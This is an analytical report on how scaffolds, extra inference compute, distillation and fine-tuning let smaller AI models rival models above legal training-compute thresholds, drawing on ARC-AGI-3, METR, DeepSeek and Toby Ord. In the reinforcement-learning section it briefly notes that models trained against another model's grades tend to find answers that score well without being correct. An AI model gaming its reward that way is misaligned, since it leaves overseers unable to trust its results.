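| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
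|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

The headline scores of 62.7 and 99.9 per cent come from different effort settings, but the gap is nearly as large when both runs use maximum effort. The better harness, the Provider Adapter, was also cheaper at every setting. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Astra scored 34 points higher with no extra reasoning in the Provider Adapter than with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness.

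OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already explained how such a gap can arise, using tests of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the public games. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game afresh each turn from past moves and brief notes. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest entries. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction instead of dropping entries, the score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and the model produced about a sixth as much output.

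OpenAI has a commercial reason to promote these settings because it sells the interface they belong to. However, ARC Prize's own runs with Astra show an even larger gap in the same direction. The settings also match the conditions under which OpenAI trains and deploys its models, so the gap partly shows how much a poor harness can lower a model's performance. An evaluator who used one could seriously underestimate what the model does in ordinary use.

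Changing the harness and the model together can cause the opposite error. Several reports compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent, which came from the Standard harness. The Next Web also made this comparison but later corrected it. On the Standard harness, changing the model raised the score from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent. That is a larger gain than the further rise to 99.9 per cent from changing the harness, although a score of 62.7 has less room to improve.

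### When a stronger model writes the scaffold

Developers can have stronger models write good scaffolds for weaker ones instead of designing them by hand. Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI4AI at Test-Time* on four benchmarks about beliefs and intentions, with questions such as where one person thinks another will look for a hidden object. The main weak model was GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, whose weights did not change.

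Each "builder" model worked in an ordinary coding environment, with instructions, an example of how to call the weak model, and 195 questions with answers. It wrote a scaffold, tested it on those questions, studied the mistakes and revised it, usually about five times. A person then ran the finished scaffold on the full set of 3,900 questions.

With a plain prompt, GPT-5.4-mini averaged 0.488 accuracy. It averaged 0.763 over 57 scaffolded runs and reached 0.912 with the best scaffold, which GPT-5.5 wrote. The larger GPT-5.4 scored only 0.619 without a scaffold. Even a scaffold that GPT-5.4-mini wrote for itself raised its accuracy by between 0.17 and 0.22.

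The builders found regular patterns in the questions and wrote ordinary programs to answer them, so these gains do not mean that the small model had learned to reason better about other people. In the best run, code or fixed rules answered 86 per cent of the questions without the model. In another run they answered all of them, with an accuracy of 0.879. Across the runs, scaffolds that did more of the work in code tended to score higher.

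BigToM, whose questions often state whether a character saw something change, was the easiest benchmark to turn into code. On average, code handled about 94 per cent of it, compared with about 36 per cent of MuMA-ToM, which involves several people and freer dialogue. The best scaffolds' accuracy fell from 0.999 on questions without nested beliefs (such as what Anne thinks Ben thinks Carol knows) to 0.700 on those with the deepest nesting.

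This makes the experiment strong evidence that scaffolds can transfer a solution to a particular kind of task, but weak evidence that they make a small model generally capable. A narrow transfer may still matter if the task is dangerous. The European rules for counting compute include what a stronger model uses to write private training data for a weaker one, but not what it uses to write a scaffold.

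### Why a model may not absorb its scaffold

Training a model on records of successful scaffolded runs may not let it work without the scaffold. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (Gai, Block and Risteski, 2026) gives a mathematical reason why this can happen when the trained model is the same size as the one inside the scaffold.

Their example is finding a route through a network of one-way streets. Checking whether a street runs directly from one junction to another takes only a table lookup. A scaffold can find the route with a model that does only this check. It keeps a list of the junctions it has reached, uses the model to check which streets lead out of them, adds any new junctions, and repeats until it reaches the destination or runs out of streets. For a network of 1,000 junctions, this takes at most a million lookups and a small amount of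 memory.

Without the scaffold, the student has to answer from the whole map. A transformer, the design behind most language models, passes its input through a fixed number of layers, so a larger map does not give it more consecutive steps before it produces its next token. Under standard assumptions about numerical precision, a transformer can solve only problems in TC0, the class of problems that fixed-depth circuits can solve with simple gates, including gates that output the majority value of their inputs.

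Route-finding belongs to another class, NL, which contains the problems a machine can solve with very little memory if it can guess at each step. To find a route, the machine only needs to store the current junction and guess the next one. Route-finding is among the hardest problems in NL, so a TC0 circuit design for it would lead to one for every other problem in NL.

The proof assumes that NL contains problems outside TC0, meaning that some searches that need little memory cannot be done in a fixed number of parallel steps, even with a very large number of simple gates. Most complexity theorists believe this, but nobody has proved it. If it is true, no student of fixed depth and reasonable size can solve every route-finding problem, although the scaffold can.

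The result still holds if the student writes out a little reasoning first, as long as the reasoning's length grows only logarithmically with the input's size. There are then few enough possible reasoning texts for a circuit to check them all in parallel. The proof doesn't cover longer reasoning, which is a serious restriction now that many models write thousands of tokens before they answer. The proof also shows only that the student must fail on some inputs, so it could still do well on the maps it is given in practice.

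Gai and colleagues also tested the idea with real models. They gave competition mathematics problems to Qwen3-1.7B, an open-weight model with 1.7 billion parameters, with its long-reasoning mode turned off. Their scaffold called the model 85 times to write independent solutions and then combine them in stages. It solved 43.6 per cent of the problems, compared with about 31 per cent for a single call. They then trained the same model on transcripts of successful runs, and its accuracy levelled off near 36 per cent. Adjusting more of the weights made little difference, but a 4-billion-parameter model trained the same way matched the scaffold's accuracy.

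Smaller experiments on matching brackets and a box-pushing puzzle gave similar results. A student the same size as the base model performed close to that model's level, whatever the mix of training data, while large enough students matched the scaffold. When the researchers replaced the search with a simpler rule (delete the last few tokens and try again), a student of the original size could match the results of that rule on familiar problems. In a separate arithmetic task, a model matched its scaffold once it learned to write out almost every step of the calculation.

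A developer near a compute threshold may therefore need a larger student model to build the scaffold's ability into the weights, and a larger model usually takes more compute to train. If the developer keeps the scaffold instead, the extra computation happens at run time, where the thresholds do not count it.

### Do better models make scaffolds redundant?

However, developers now train models to plan, use tools and recover from errors, as DeepSeek did with V3.2. A model that does these things by itself gains less from a scaffold that prescribes them.

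In February 2026, METR compared the time horizons of two models on simple and elaborate scaffolds. It ran Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in ReAct and Claude Code, and OpenAI's GPT-5 in Triframe and Codex. To test whether the differences were real, METR recalculated the results on many random resamples of its data. Claude Code outperformed ReAct in 50.7 per cent of the samples, about what chance would produce if the two were equally good. Codex outperformed Triframe in 14.5 per cent, so it may have been slightly worse, but the difference was not statistically significant.

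The commercial products had some disadvantages in this test. They were designed to work with a person who checks in, and GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended by offering further help when there was no user to respond. METR also used the ordinary GPT-5 rather than the version specialised for Codex, though it doubted that the specialised version would more than double the time horizon. Giving Opus 4.5 four times as many tokens in Claude Code hardly changed its preliminary result, so a shortage of computation probably does not explain the products' results.

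*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* found a similar pattern on coding tasks. For the same model, success rates on different scaffolds were within 8 percentage points of each other, and only the largest difference was statistically clear. But the number of tokens used per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40. A poor scaffold may therefore solve about as many tasks as a good one while using far more tokens.

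Elaborate scaffolds can also make strong models perform worse. Qian and colleagues repeated part of their experiment with Google's Gemini-3.5-flash. Scaffolds raised its average score from 0.761 to 0.871, but nearly all of the gain came from BigToM, the benchmark that was easiest to turn into code. In 9 of 20 pairings of a builder with a benchmark, the scaffold lowered the model's score. Scaffolds did not lower the weaker GPT-5.4-mini's score in any of the matching pairings.

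However, METR's test compared four scaffolds with one another, not with a bare model, and all four provided a loop, tools and a record of the work. The evidence therefore supports the view that better models make elaborate instructions and committees unnecessary, at least on software tasks, where files can preserve earlier work and test results show what went wrong. It does not suggest that a model could do those tasks without being able to run code.

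The case for scaffolds is strongest when a task requires more than the model can hold or calculate in one go. Astra needed its earlier reasoning to play the ARC-AGI-3 games efficiently, and DeepSeek-V3.2 did much better at web research when its scaffold handled long records well. Better models may also do some of the scaffold's work themselves. When ARC Prize gave Astra a harness for running code, the model wrote its own tools for each game, including a maze solver and a program that predicted patrol movements. Astra wrote part of its own scaffold this way, but it still needed software to run the code.

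It is less clear whether scaffolds help small models more than large ones. GPT-5.4-mini gained more than Gemini-3.5-flash because it had more mistakes left to correct. But Davidson and colleagues found that many enhancements work only once a model is large enough, and that prompting a model to reason step by step usually helped larger models more. A very weak model may be unable to use the error messages a scaffold returns.

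## How far can computation at run time replace computation in training?

Extra computation at run time can usually make up for about a tenfold cut in training compute, and for much more on a few kinds of task. This typically takes ten to a hundred times as much computation per answer. It works best when a program can check answers with little computation. It fails when the model has almost no chance of producing a right answer, or when nobody can tell which of its answers is right.

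### Longer reasoning, repeated attempts and search

The simplest way to use more inference compute is to let the model reason for longer before it answers. A model that writes 20,000 tokens instead of 200 can split a problem into steps, notice a mistake and start again. Longer reasoning suits long calculations, where each step depends on the last, but a model can also pursue a wrong idea for thousands of tokens.

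The computation needed for reasoning grows faster than the length of the reasoning. In *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025) put the computation for each new token at the usual two operations per parameter plus an amount that grows with the length of the text so far, because the model compares each token with the earlier ones. Developers have found ways to limit this growth. *DeepSeek-V3.2* describes a small component that uses little computation to pick out 2,048 earlier tokens for the full comparison, even when the text is 128,000 tokens long.

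A developer can also run many separate attempts and choose among them. If each attempt succeeds with a small probability p, it takes about 0.7/p attempts to have an even chance of at least one success. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 tries therefore needs about 700 attempts, and a weaker model that solves it once in 10,000 needs about 7,000. In this case, ten times the inference compute lets the weaker model match the stronger one, provided there is a way to recognise the right answer.

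As in a scaffold, automatic tests, a second model or a majority vote can do this. A vote helps only if the right answer is the most common one. If a model gives the right answer 30 per cent of the time and one particular wrong answer 40 per cent of the time, more votes make that wrong answer more likely to win.

Search combines the two methods by extending several partial solutions, dropping the weak ones and continuing from the rest. Game-playing programs have done this for decades, and the LATS agent in the 2023 survey by Davidson and colleagues applied it to actions.

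With all of these methods, accuracy tends to rise linearly with the logarithm of the computation. If going from 1,000 to 10,000 tokens adds ten percentage points, gaining another ten requires increasing to 100,000 tokens. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues also derive this pattern from a mathematical model of reasoning.

### Why reinforcement learning made longer reasoning pay

Before late 2024, language models gained little from extra computation at run time, because their individual attempts were often poor and they lost track of long texts. In *Position*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI attribute the later improvement to reinforcement learning.

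Most text on the internet presents finished answers without the false starts behind them, so pre-training offers few examples of self-correction. Reinforcement learning rewards correct final answers. Habits such as checking a step or abandoning a dead end lead to more correct answers, so training makes those habits more common. The model can then use extra tokens to check and correct its work.

*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) cites an estimate that, on three tests of science and mathematics, a model without reasoning training would have needed about ten times the training compute to match a similar model with it. That figure combines the effects of the reasoning training and the longer answers. The reasoning training also uses compute, and how to treat that compute depends on the laws' counting rules.

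Developers can also adjust how long a model thinks. DeepSeek normally subtracts points for long answers during reinforcement learning, to limit the computation each answer takes. For an experimental variant called V3.2-Speciale, it reduced that penalty and trained only on reasoning data.

### The trade-off curve

Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in *Trading off compute in training and inference*, tried to measure how much inference compute it takes to replace a given amount of training compute. They collected results for several techniques and drew curves through the combinations of training and inference compute that give equal performance. For most language tasks, except those that need particular facts, they expected that a developer could use about one order of magnitude (a factor of ten) less training compute by using one to two orders of magnitude more inference compute. For tasks that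 break down into easier steps, they expected two to three orders of magnitude more inference compute to replace about two orders of magnitude of training compute.

The table gives the widest range over which they thought each technique could trade between training compute and run-time compute, with their orders of magnitude converted into factors.

| Technique | Range in training compute | Range in inference compute | Could it save training compute for models of 2023? |
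|---|---|---|---|
| Changing the balance of model size and training data | 16 times | 5 times | No, they already used close to the minimum |
| Tree search, in the board game Hex | 40 times | 40 times | Partly |
| Pruning (removing unimportant weights) | About 10 times | About 10 times | No, it adds training to make the model cheaper to run |
| Repeated attempts, costly checking | 10 times | 28 times | Yes |
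| Repeated attempts, cheap checking | 1,000 times | 1 million times | Yes |

The curves are roughly L-shaped, because each kind of compute eventually stops being able to replace the other. The first row shows why. It relies on a scaling law that researchers at DeepMind fitted in 2022:

loss = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants. If a developer makes the model larger on a fixed training budget, each token takes more computation to produce. The second term shrinks, but the budget covers fewer training tokens, so the third term grows and eventually cancels the benefit. If the developer instead keeps the model small and trains it on more text, the third term shrinks towards zero but E + A/N^a stays the same, so beyond some point more training hardly helps.

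The number of useful attempts also has a lower and an upper limit. A developer must make at least one attempt, so inference compute cannot be reduced below that. At the upper end, mistakes in choosing among the attempts limit the gain from making more. When AlphaCode, a DeepMind system for programming contests, had to choose ten of its candidate programs to submit, its success rate levelled off as the number of candidates grew. The rate kept rising when the researchers counted a problem as solved if any candidate was right.

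The enormous range in the last row comes from that second case, and Villalobos and Atkinson had little confidence in it because they had extended their curve over twice the range of the data, and a similar test on mathematics problems did level off. They also expected few economically important tasks to combine cheap checking with harmless failures. Their examples included chip design and hacking. Hacking is one of the dangers the thresholds are supposed to catch, and an attacker can often test an attack on a private copy of the target's software.

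Techniques that work in the same way have a smaller combined effect than the sum of their separate effects. Villalobos and Atkinson thought that combining techniques could save two to three orders of magnitude of training compute. Epoch AI, which published their report, still describes a similar trade-off between training and inference compute in *Train once deploy many*. It works over a limited range, often a few orders of magnitude, with diminishing returns outside it.

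### What newer models show

The 2023 estimates came before the reasoning models, which Ruiloba Portilla's analysis, published in August 2026, covers. He did the work on a fellowship with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence, enforced partly through training-compute thresholds. He combined scores and token counts from the testing firm Artificial Analysis with Epoch AI's estimates of training compute.

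For each of four tests, he sorted the results into eight bands by the number of tokens used and averaged the ten best scores in each band. The tests were GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions), AIME 2025, Humanity's Last Exam and a test of reasoning over long documents. On all four, scores rose with the number of tokens and then flattened or fell. He found the same pattern among the models released in each half-year he examined. Newer models scored higher for the same number of tokens and could usually make use of more tokens, but the gain from each tenfold increase in tokens showed no consistent trend.

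He then grouped the models by training compute and found that those with more scored higher at any given number of tokens. Models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens to reach 70 per cent on GPQA Diamond, while those trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300. Ruiloba Portilla describes this as a gap of 1.4 orders of magnitude and notes that it fits the 2023 estimate.

The arithmetic is slightly off. Dividing 1.6 million by 111,300 gives 14.4, or 1.16 orders of magnitude. A gap of 1.4 orders of magnitude would be a factor of 25.

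The gap in computation is smaller still, because a smaller model performs fewer operations for each token. Developers who want the best result from a training budget usually increase parameters and data by the same factor, so ten times the training compute means about 3.2 times as many parameters. If that holds here, the smaller models used 14.4 times as many tokens but only 14.4/3.2, or about 4.5, times as many operations, which is 0.65 orders of magnitude. The gap in compute per token can be narrower for mixture-of-experts models. If the larger models used only 1.4 times as many active parameters, as in the pair of OpenAI models discussed below, the factor would be about 10. On this test, then, a tenfold reduction in training compute required between about 4.5 and 10 times as much inference compute, less than the published figure suggests.

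These figures are imprecise. Each group covers half an order of magnitude of training compute, so two groups nominally ten times apart could contain models that differ by anything from 3 to 32 times. Developers seldom publish training compute, so many of the values are estimates. The groups also contain models from different companies and dates, and a recent small model may do well because of better data or distillation rather than longer reasoning.

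Comparing two models from the same release avoids part of this problem. In 2025, OpenAI released the open-weight models gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b together. They use 3.6 billion and 5.1 billion parameters per token. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained them with about 5.5 × 10^23 and 4.9 × 10^24 FLOP, a ninefold difference. Both estimates are below the European threshold of 10^25.

The larger model scored higher than the smaller one on every test at every number of tokens, but the benefit of longer reasoning varied by test. On SciCode, a set of programming problems from scientific research, the larger model gained 5.15 times as much as the smaller one from the same proportional increase in tokens. On tau2-bench, where an agent uses tools to handle customer-service requests, the smaller model gained at least as much as the larger one. Ruiloba Portilla suggests that the smaller model is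 capable of the easier tasks, but that harder and longer ones require more than it can work out by reasoning longer.

If that is right, inference compute is a poor replacement for training on the long, difficult tasks that matter most for autonomy. He says the reverse in one sentence of his conclusions, that the substitution works best on such tasks, but his comparison doesn't support it. The comparison is weak evidence either way, because each gain comes from only two settings of reasoning effort, and a ratio between two small differences can easily be large by chance.

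The analysis also leaves out repeated attempts with filtering, the method with the widest range in the 2023 study. The plateaus he found therefore apply to a single run of a model, and a developer who can check answers may be able to exceed them.

### Small and cheap models that caught up

In *Recursive Self-Aggregation Unlocks Deep Thinking in Large Language Models*, Venkatraman, Jain and colleagues (2025) tested how much repeated attempts could improve the performance of a very small model. They used Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, an open-weight model with 4 billion parameters from the Chinese company Alibaba.

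The method starts with 16 independent solutions to a problem. To produce each of 16 new solutions, the system shows the model four of the old ones, picked at random, and asks it to write a better one. The new set replaces the old, and the process repeats until the model has written ten sets, or 160 solutions in all. The final answer is picked at random from the last set. No outside program checks the solutions, so the method relies on the model to reuse correct steps, even from solutions that reached a wrong answer.

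The table compares the model's accuracy, in per cent, with a single answer, with a majority vote over 160 answers, and with this method.

| Test | Single answer | Majority vote | Recursive self-aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 43.9 | 68.3 | 73.2 |
| HMMT 2025 (harder competition mathematics) | 27.2 | 35.0 | 47.6 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 49.6 | Not applicable | 56.7 |
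| Reasoning Gym, games | 53.9 | 65.2 | 69.0 |
| Reasoning Gym, pattern recognition | 42.3 | 46.1 | 52.0 |
| SuperGPQA (specialist knowledge) | 41.9 | 48.2 | 47.4 |

With these scores, the small model matched and sometimes beat single answers from DeepSeek-R1 and from OpenAI's o3-mini at its high setting, two much stronger reasoning models from early 2025. The gains were largest in mathematics and much smaller in programming and specialist knowledge, which fits the 2023 estimate that inference compute cannot easily replace missing facts. The two mathematics tests have only 30 problems each.

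The researchers also tracked how often at least one solution in a set was right. On the mathematics tests, this figure stayed roughly constant from round to round, while the average accuracy of the solutions rose towards it. So the method mostly helped the model find and spread right answers it could already produce. It did little for problems that all of the first 16 attempts got wrong.

This method also uses a lot of computation. At the maximum answer length, the 160 solutions contain about 1.3 million tokens, and the model has to read up to 4.7 million more as it combines them, for a total of about 5 × 10^16 FLOP per problem. DeepSeek-R1 uses the same 37 billion active parameters per token as DeepSeek-V3, so a single answer of 20,000 tokens takes about 1.5 × 10^15 FLOP. Anyone who can download both models would usually do better to run the larger one. R1 also shares V3's pre-training run,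 so the small model caught up with another model below the European threshold. OpenAI has not published o3-mini's training compute.

The same method also worked on a stronger model. It raised the score of Google's Gemini 3 Flash, a cheap model for its generation, from 37.8 to 59.3 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles. Flash then outscored Gemini 3 Deep Think, Google's slower reasoning system, at about a tenth of the cost. So a system that uses inference compute well can outscore one that uses more of it. The result is only weak evidence about training thresholds, however, because Google doesn't publish the training compute of either system.

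DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale is the most striking case relevant to the thresholds. DeepSeek reports that the model reasoned about as well as Google's Gemini-3.0-Pro and reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Goemans and colleagues say that DeepSeek-V3.2 outscored the generally superior Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by reasoning for longer, using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. They don't name the variant, but DeepSeek says Speciale matched Gemini, while the standard V3.2 was comparable to GPT-5.

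V3.2's training took roughly 4 × 10^24 FLOP by the company's figures. This includes the original run, the extra pre-training and a post-training budget of a little over 10 per cent, but not the work that turned V3 into V3.1. Even with that work, the total is probably below the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP. V3.2 nonetheless performed like one of the best models of its day on competition mathematics and programming.

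Inference compute accounts for only part of that achievement, because Speciale was also trained differently, partly with data and a scoring method from DeepSeek's work on mathematical proofs. A model that matches the leaders on olympiad problems can still be well behind them as an agent. DeepSeek developed Speciale purely for reasoning, and reports that the gap between open models and the best closed ones was widening on complex tasks.

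### Could inference lift a 10^24 model to the level of 10^27?

The philosopher Toby Ord has made two arguments about what this means for compute thresholds. The first concerns inference at deployment, when somebody runs a finished model. In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, Ord (2025) gives the example of a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that performs like one trained with 10^27 when given 10,000 times as much inference compute. Its training compute would be far below both the European and American thresholds, but it would perform like a model above them.

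The example follows from a rule of thumb in an earlier version of the essay, *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

Under this rule, four orders of magnitude of inference compute are equivalent to 2.8 of training compute, which raises the model's effective training compute from 10^24 to about 10^26.8. The rate of 0.7 is reasonable because it lies within the 2023 range of 0.5 to 1, and the corrected GPQA figure gives 0.86 per order of magnitude of tokens. Applying the 0.7 rate across four orders of magnitude is doubtful, because the measured curves usually flatten well before that.

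Ord acknowledges the plateaus but expects better methods to push them back. His evidence is a chart from the ARC Prize Foundation in which OpenAI's o3 used 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini and was still improving. However, o1-mini and o3 were trained differently, so the chart doesn't show what a single model would gain from 10,000 times the compute.

The evidence supports a weaker version of the argument. A model no more than about a factor of ten below a training-compute threshold can often match what a model above it achieves with a single answer. Making up a factor of 1,000 is plausible only where answers are easy to check, as in some programming and hacking tasks.

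Ord has also softened his conclusion. In February 2025 he wrote that inference scaling threatened to break governance by training compute. By October he wrote that it complicates thresholds without necessarily making them useless, since the most capable models will probably still need a lot of training compute.

### Who can afford the extra computation?

A large inference budget is expensive for a company with millions of users. If each answer takes 100 times as much computation, the same chips can serve only 1 per cent as many requests. Developers also have very unequal resources. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* reports that in one year Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

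The cost is much lower for someone with a single hard problem. Suppose a model of DeepSeek-V3's size normally writes 10,000 tokens per answer and somebody pays for 10,000 times as many, or 100 million. Ignoring the extra cost of long records, this takes about 7 × 10^18 FLOP, or about $5 at the 2024 rental prices that Heim and Koessler assumed for training. Chips generate text less efficiently than they train models, so the real cost could easily be ten times as high, or about $50. An agent on a long task might normally use a million tokens, and the same multiple would then cost at least $500.

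Time may be a tighter limit than money. At 100 tokens a second, a single chain of 100 million tokens would take more than 11 days, while 10,000 parallel attempts of 10,000 tokens each would take under two minutes, given enough chips. Large token budgets are therefore most practical for tasks that a user can attempt many times in parallel.

Ord also argues that high inference costs make stolen or open-weight models less valuable to anyone who wants to run them on a large scale, but hardly deter someone who needs a few very good answers, for instance on how to obtain a weapon. Using more computation at run time makes more models good enough for that person.

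Prices are also falling fast. Ruiloba Portilla estimated the cost of running Artificial Analysis's full set of tests on the cheapest model that reached a given score. The median fall was 73-fold per year, but the figure is very sensitive to the method. Weighting each score level by the precision of its trend gave 32,000-fold, mostly because of o1, the first reasoning model, which was very expensive. Without the score level that o1 distorted, the same method gave 27-fold. He also cites an earlier Epoch AI estimate of 9- to 900-fold, depending on the test, with a median of 50-fold.

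If costs fell 73-fold in a year, a result that costs $10,000 today would then cost about $140. But these figures track the cost of reaching a level of performance rather than the cost of running a particular model, and much of the fall comes from newer, smaller models that need less computation to reach the same score. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues cite a 90 per cent fall in the cost of a unit of inference over 18 months, which is less than fivefold per year. That rate is closer to what the owner of an existing model could expect.

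Ord has argued elsewhere that inference costs will remain a burden because a company pays them again for every use. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* replies that this may be overstated, since the cost of reaching a given capability falls so quickly. This matters for thresholds too, because many people may be able to afford a capability a year or two after it first appears, even if only a large company can afford it at first.

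### Is spending shifting from training to inference?

Inference was already a large share of AI computing before reasoning models existed. According to figures that Ellis-Mohr and colleagues collected, inference took 60 per cent of the energy Google used for machine learning between 2019 and 2021, and Meta reported a 65 per cent share for a language model in 2022. A model's inference has used as much computation as its training once it has generated about three tokens for every token in its training data, which is about 44 trillion tokens for DeepSeek-V3.

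More recent figures suggest that agents' share of this work is growing rapidly. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that capacity for agentic inference grew 4.6-fold in a year, while total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Capacity can also grow when each chip handles more tokens, so these figures don't directly measure how companies divide their budgets.

The change is also visible inside training. During reinforcement learning, a model spends much of its time generating attempts, which is the same kind of computation as answering a user. Ord cites reports that xAI used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training when it built Grok 4. DeepSeek also used a much larger share of its compute for post-training with V3.2 than with V3.

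Spending on inference and training can rise together. A company that expects billions of requests has a reason to train a small model for much longer than usual, because the small model saves money on every request. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* describes this practice, and Ruiloba Portilla finds that models have shrunk by about half every 15 months relative to the size that would make best use of their training compute. This commercial incentive raises the training compute used for a model of a given size, and can take a model over a legal threshold. Someone who plans to run a model only a few times has the opposite incentive, to save on training and spend heavily on each answer.

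### Inference that trains the next model

Ord's second argument concerns inference during training. A developer gives a model a large inference budget to produce better answers than usual, then trains a new model to give those answers directly. The new model gets the same large budget and produces even better answers, and the cycle repeats. This is called iterated distillation and amplification.

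Training a network on the results of its own search worked very well in one case, AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 system for the board game Go. The system began as a randomly initialised network. In each round, it played 25,000 games against itself, using a tree search that consulted the network thousands of times before choosing a move. The network was then trained to predict the moves the search had chosen and the winner of each game. After 29 million games, the system reached an estimated rating of 5,185, while the best human players were in the low 3,000s. Without search, the network was rated 3,055, about the level of a professional.

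The last figure matters most for the thresholds. The inference compute used during training had permanently improved the network, so it no longer needed a large compute budget to play well.

Language models may not repeat the result in Go, where an exact rule determines who has won and so gave the search a reliable signal. Mathematics and programming have signals almost as reliable, but most other work does not. A model may also be too small to learn to do unaided what it can do with a lot of computation at run time, as Gai and colleagues found when they trained one on its own scaffolded runs. Ord lists this among the possible obstacles, along with an early plateau and the need for years of engineering. In October 2025, he noted that no laboratory had visibly succeeded with the method for language models.

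DeepSeek-V3.2 provides some evidence that a single step of the cycle can work. DeepSeek distilled its specialists into a general model, which started from the same base model as they did and performed only slightly worse. More reinforcement learning effectively closed the gap. But the specialists had improved through reinforcement learning rather than a bigger inference budget, and DeepSeek doesn't describe repeating the process to make further gains.

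Ruiloba Portilla finds this second argument harder to dismiss than the first. He points to falling prices and smaller models, which make it cheap to generate large amounts of reasoning for training. Those conditions are necessary for the cycle but weak evidence that anyone is running it, since companies also want cheap models for serving their customers.

Ord assumed that such a process would take a model over the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP, because inference during training counts towards the total. That depends on how much compute was used to train the starting model. A developer that began with a model like DeepSeek-V3, generated a trillion private tokens in each round and trained on all of them would use about 3 × 10^23 FLOP per round. It could complete 22 rounds before reaching the European threshold, and more than 300 before reaching the American threshold of 10^26.

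## What do fine-tuning and distillation add to a smaller model?

Fine-tuning and distillation can greatly improve a small model at the kinds of tasks the training covers, often using a few per cent or less of the pre-training compute. Small models trained on a stronger model's work now fix real software bugs nearly as often as that stronger model. The gains are narrower than those from more pre-training. With distillation, most of the compute behind the gain may also have gone into training the teacher, and the laws don't count that compute towards the student's total.

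### Supervised fine-tuning

Suppose a developer wants a small model to fix bugs. For supervised fine-tuning, the developer collects worked examples, each containing a bug report and the commands and edits that fixed the bug. The model reads an example and, at each point, assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Its loss at that point is

loss = −log(probability of the token in the example)

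If the model gives the example's token a probability of 20 per cent, the loss is 1.61, compared with 0.69 at 50 per cent. Training adjusts the weights slightly to make the token more likely, then moves on, usually going through the whole collection several times.

Fine-tuning uses the same calculation as pre-training and differs mainly in using a much smaller, carefully chosen collection of text. When fine-tuning agents, developers often exclude tool output from the loss, so the model learns which command to run next rather than how to predict error messages.

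This method's main weakness is that the model copies whatever the examples contain. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) argues that solutions written by people, like most text on the internet, often leave out the reflection and checking behind the answer.

### Reinforcement learning on tasks a program can check

DeepSeek therefore tried training a model without any worked examples. It took the base model of DeepSeek-V3, applied reinforcement learning alone, and called the result R1-Zero. Each training step worked as follows:

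1. The model received 32 questions in subjects such as mathematics and programming, and wrote 16 answers to each.
2. A program marked the answers, by comparing a final number with the known solution or running code on test cases. Answers also earned credit for using the required format.
3. For each answer, the system subtracted the average score of its group of 16 and divided the result by the group's standard deviation.
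4. The training procedure made answers with a positive result more likely and answers with a negative result less likely. It limited the size of each change and penalised the model for drifting too far from a recent copy of itself.

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right and score 1, while the others score 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 answers are wrong, each gets 0 and the model learns nothing about solving that question.

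Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's average score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. A majority vote over several answers raised it to 86.7 per cent. The model also began to write longer answers and revisit its earlier reasoning without being shown how.

This method needs a reliable way to grade answers. DeepSeek avoided using another model to grade reasoning tasks, because during long training runs the model being trained tends to find answers that score well without being correct.

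### How much compute did the reasoning gains take?

Epoch AI, in its article with Google DeepMind's policy writers, gives somewhat different figures for R1-Zero: a rise from 10 to 71 per cent after 8,000 steps, using one-fifth as much compute as pre-training. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025), an early account of DeepSeek's results, also gives 71 per cent, but with a starting score of 15.6 per cent. DeepSeek reports in its paper that performance jumped at step 8,200, when it doubled the maximum length of an answer, so the 71 per cent figure probably describes the model just before that change.

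One-fifth looks too high. In 10,400 steps the model wrote about 5.3 million answers, which would contain about 210 billion tokens if all were the maximum length. By the usual estimate, writing a token takes two operations per active parameter and training on it takes six. Comparing the model with its recent copy takes another two. The total would be about 8 × 10^22 FLOP, or 2.4 per cent of the compute for V3's main training run.

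This estimate leaves out the extra computation for long texts, which could double or triple the figure. But it also assumes the longest possible answers, while DeepSeek describes reasoning of hundreds to thousands of tokens, so a few per cent is more likely than a fifth. Either way, R1-Zero's total stays well below the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

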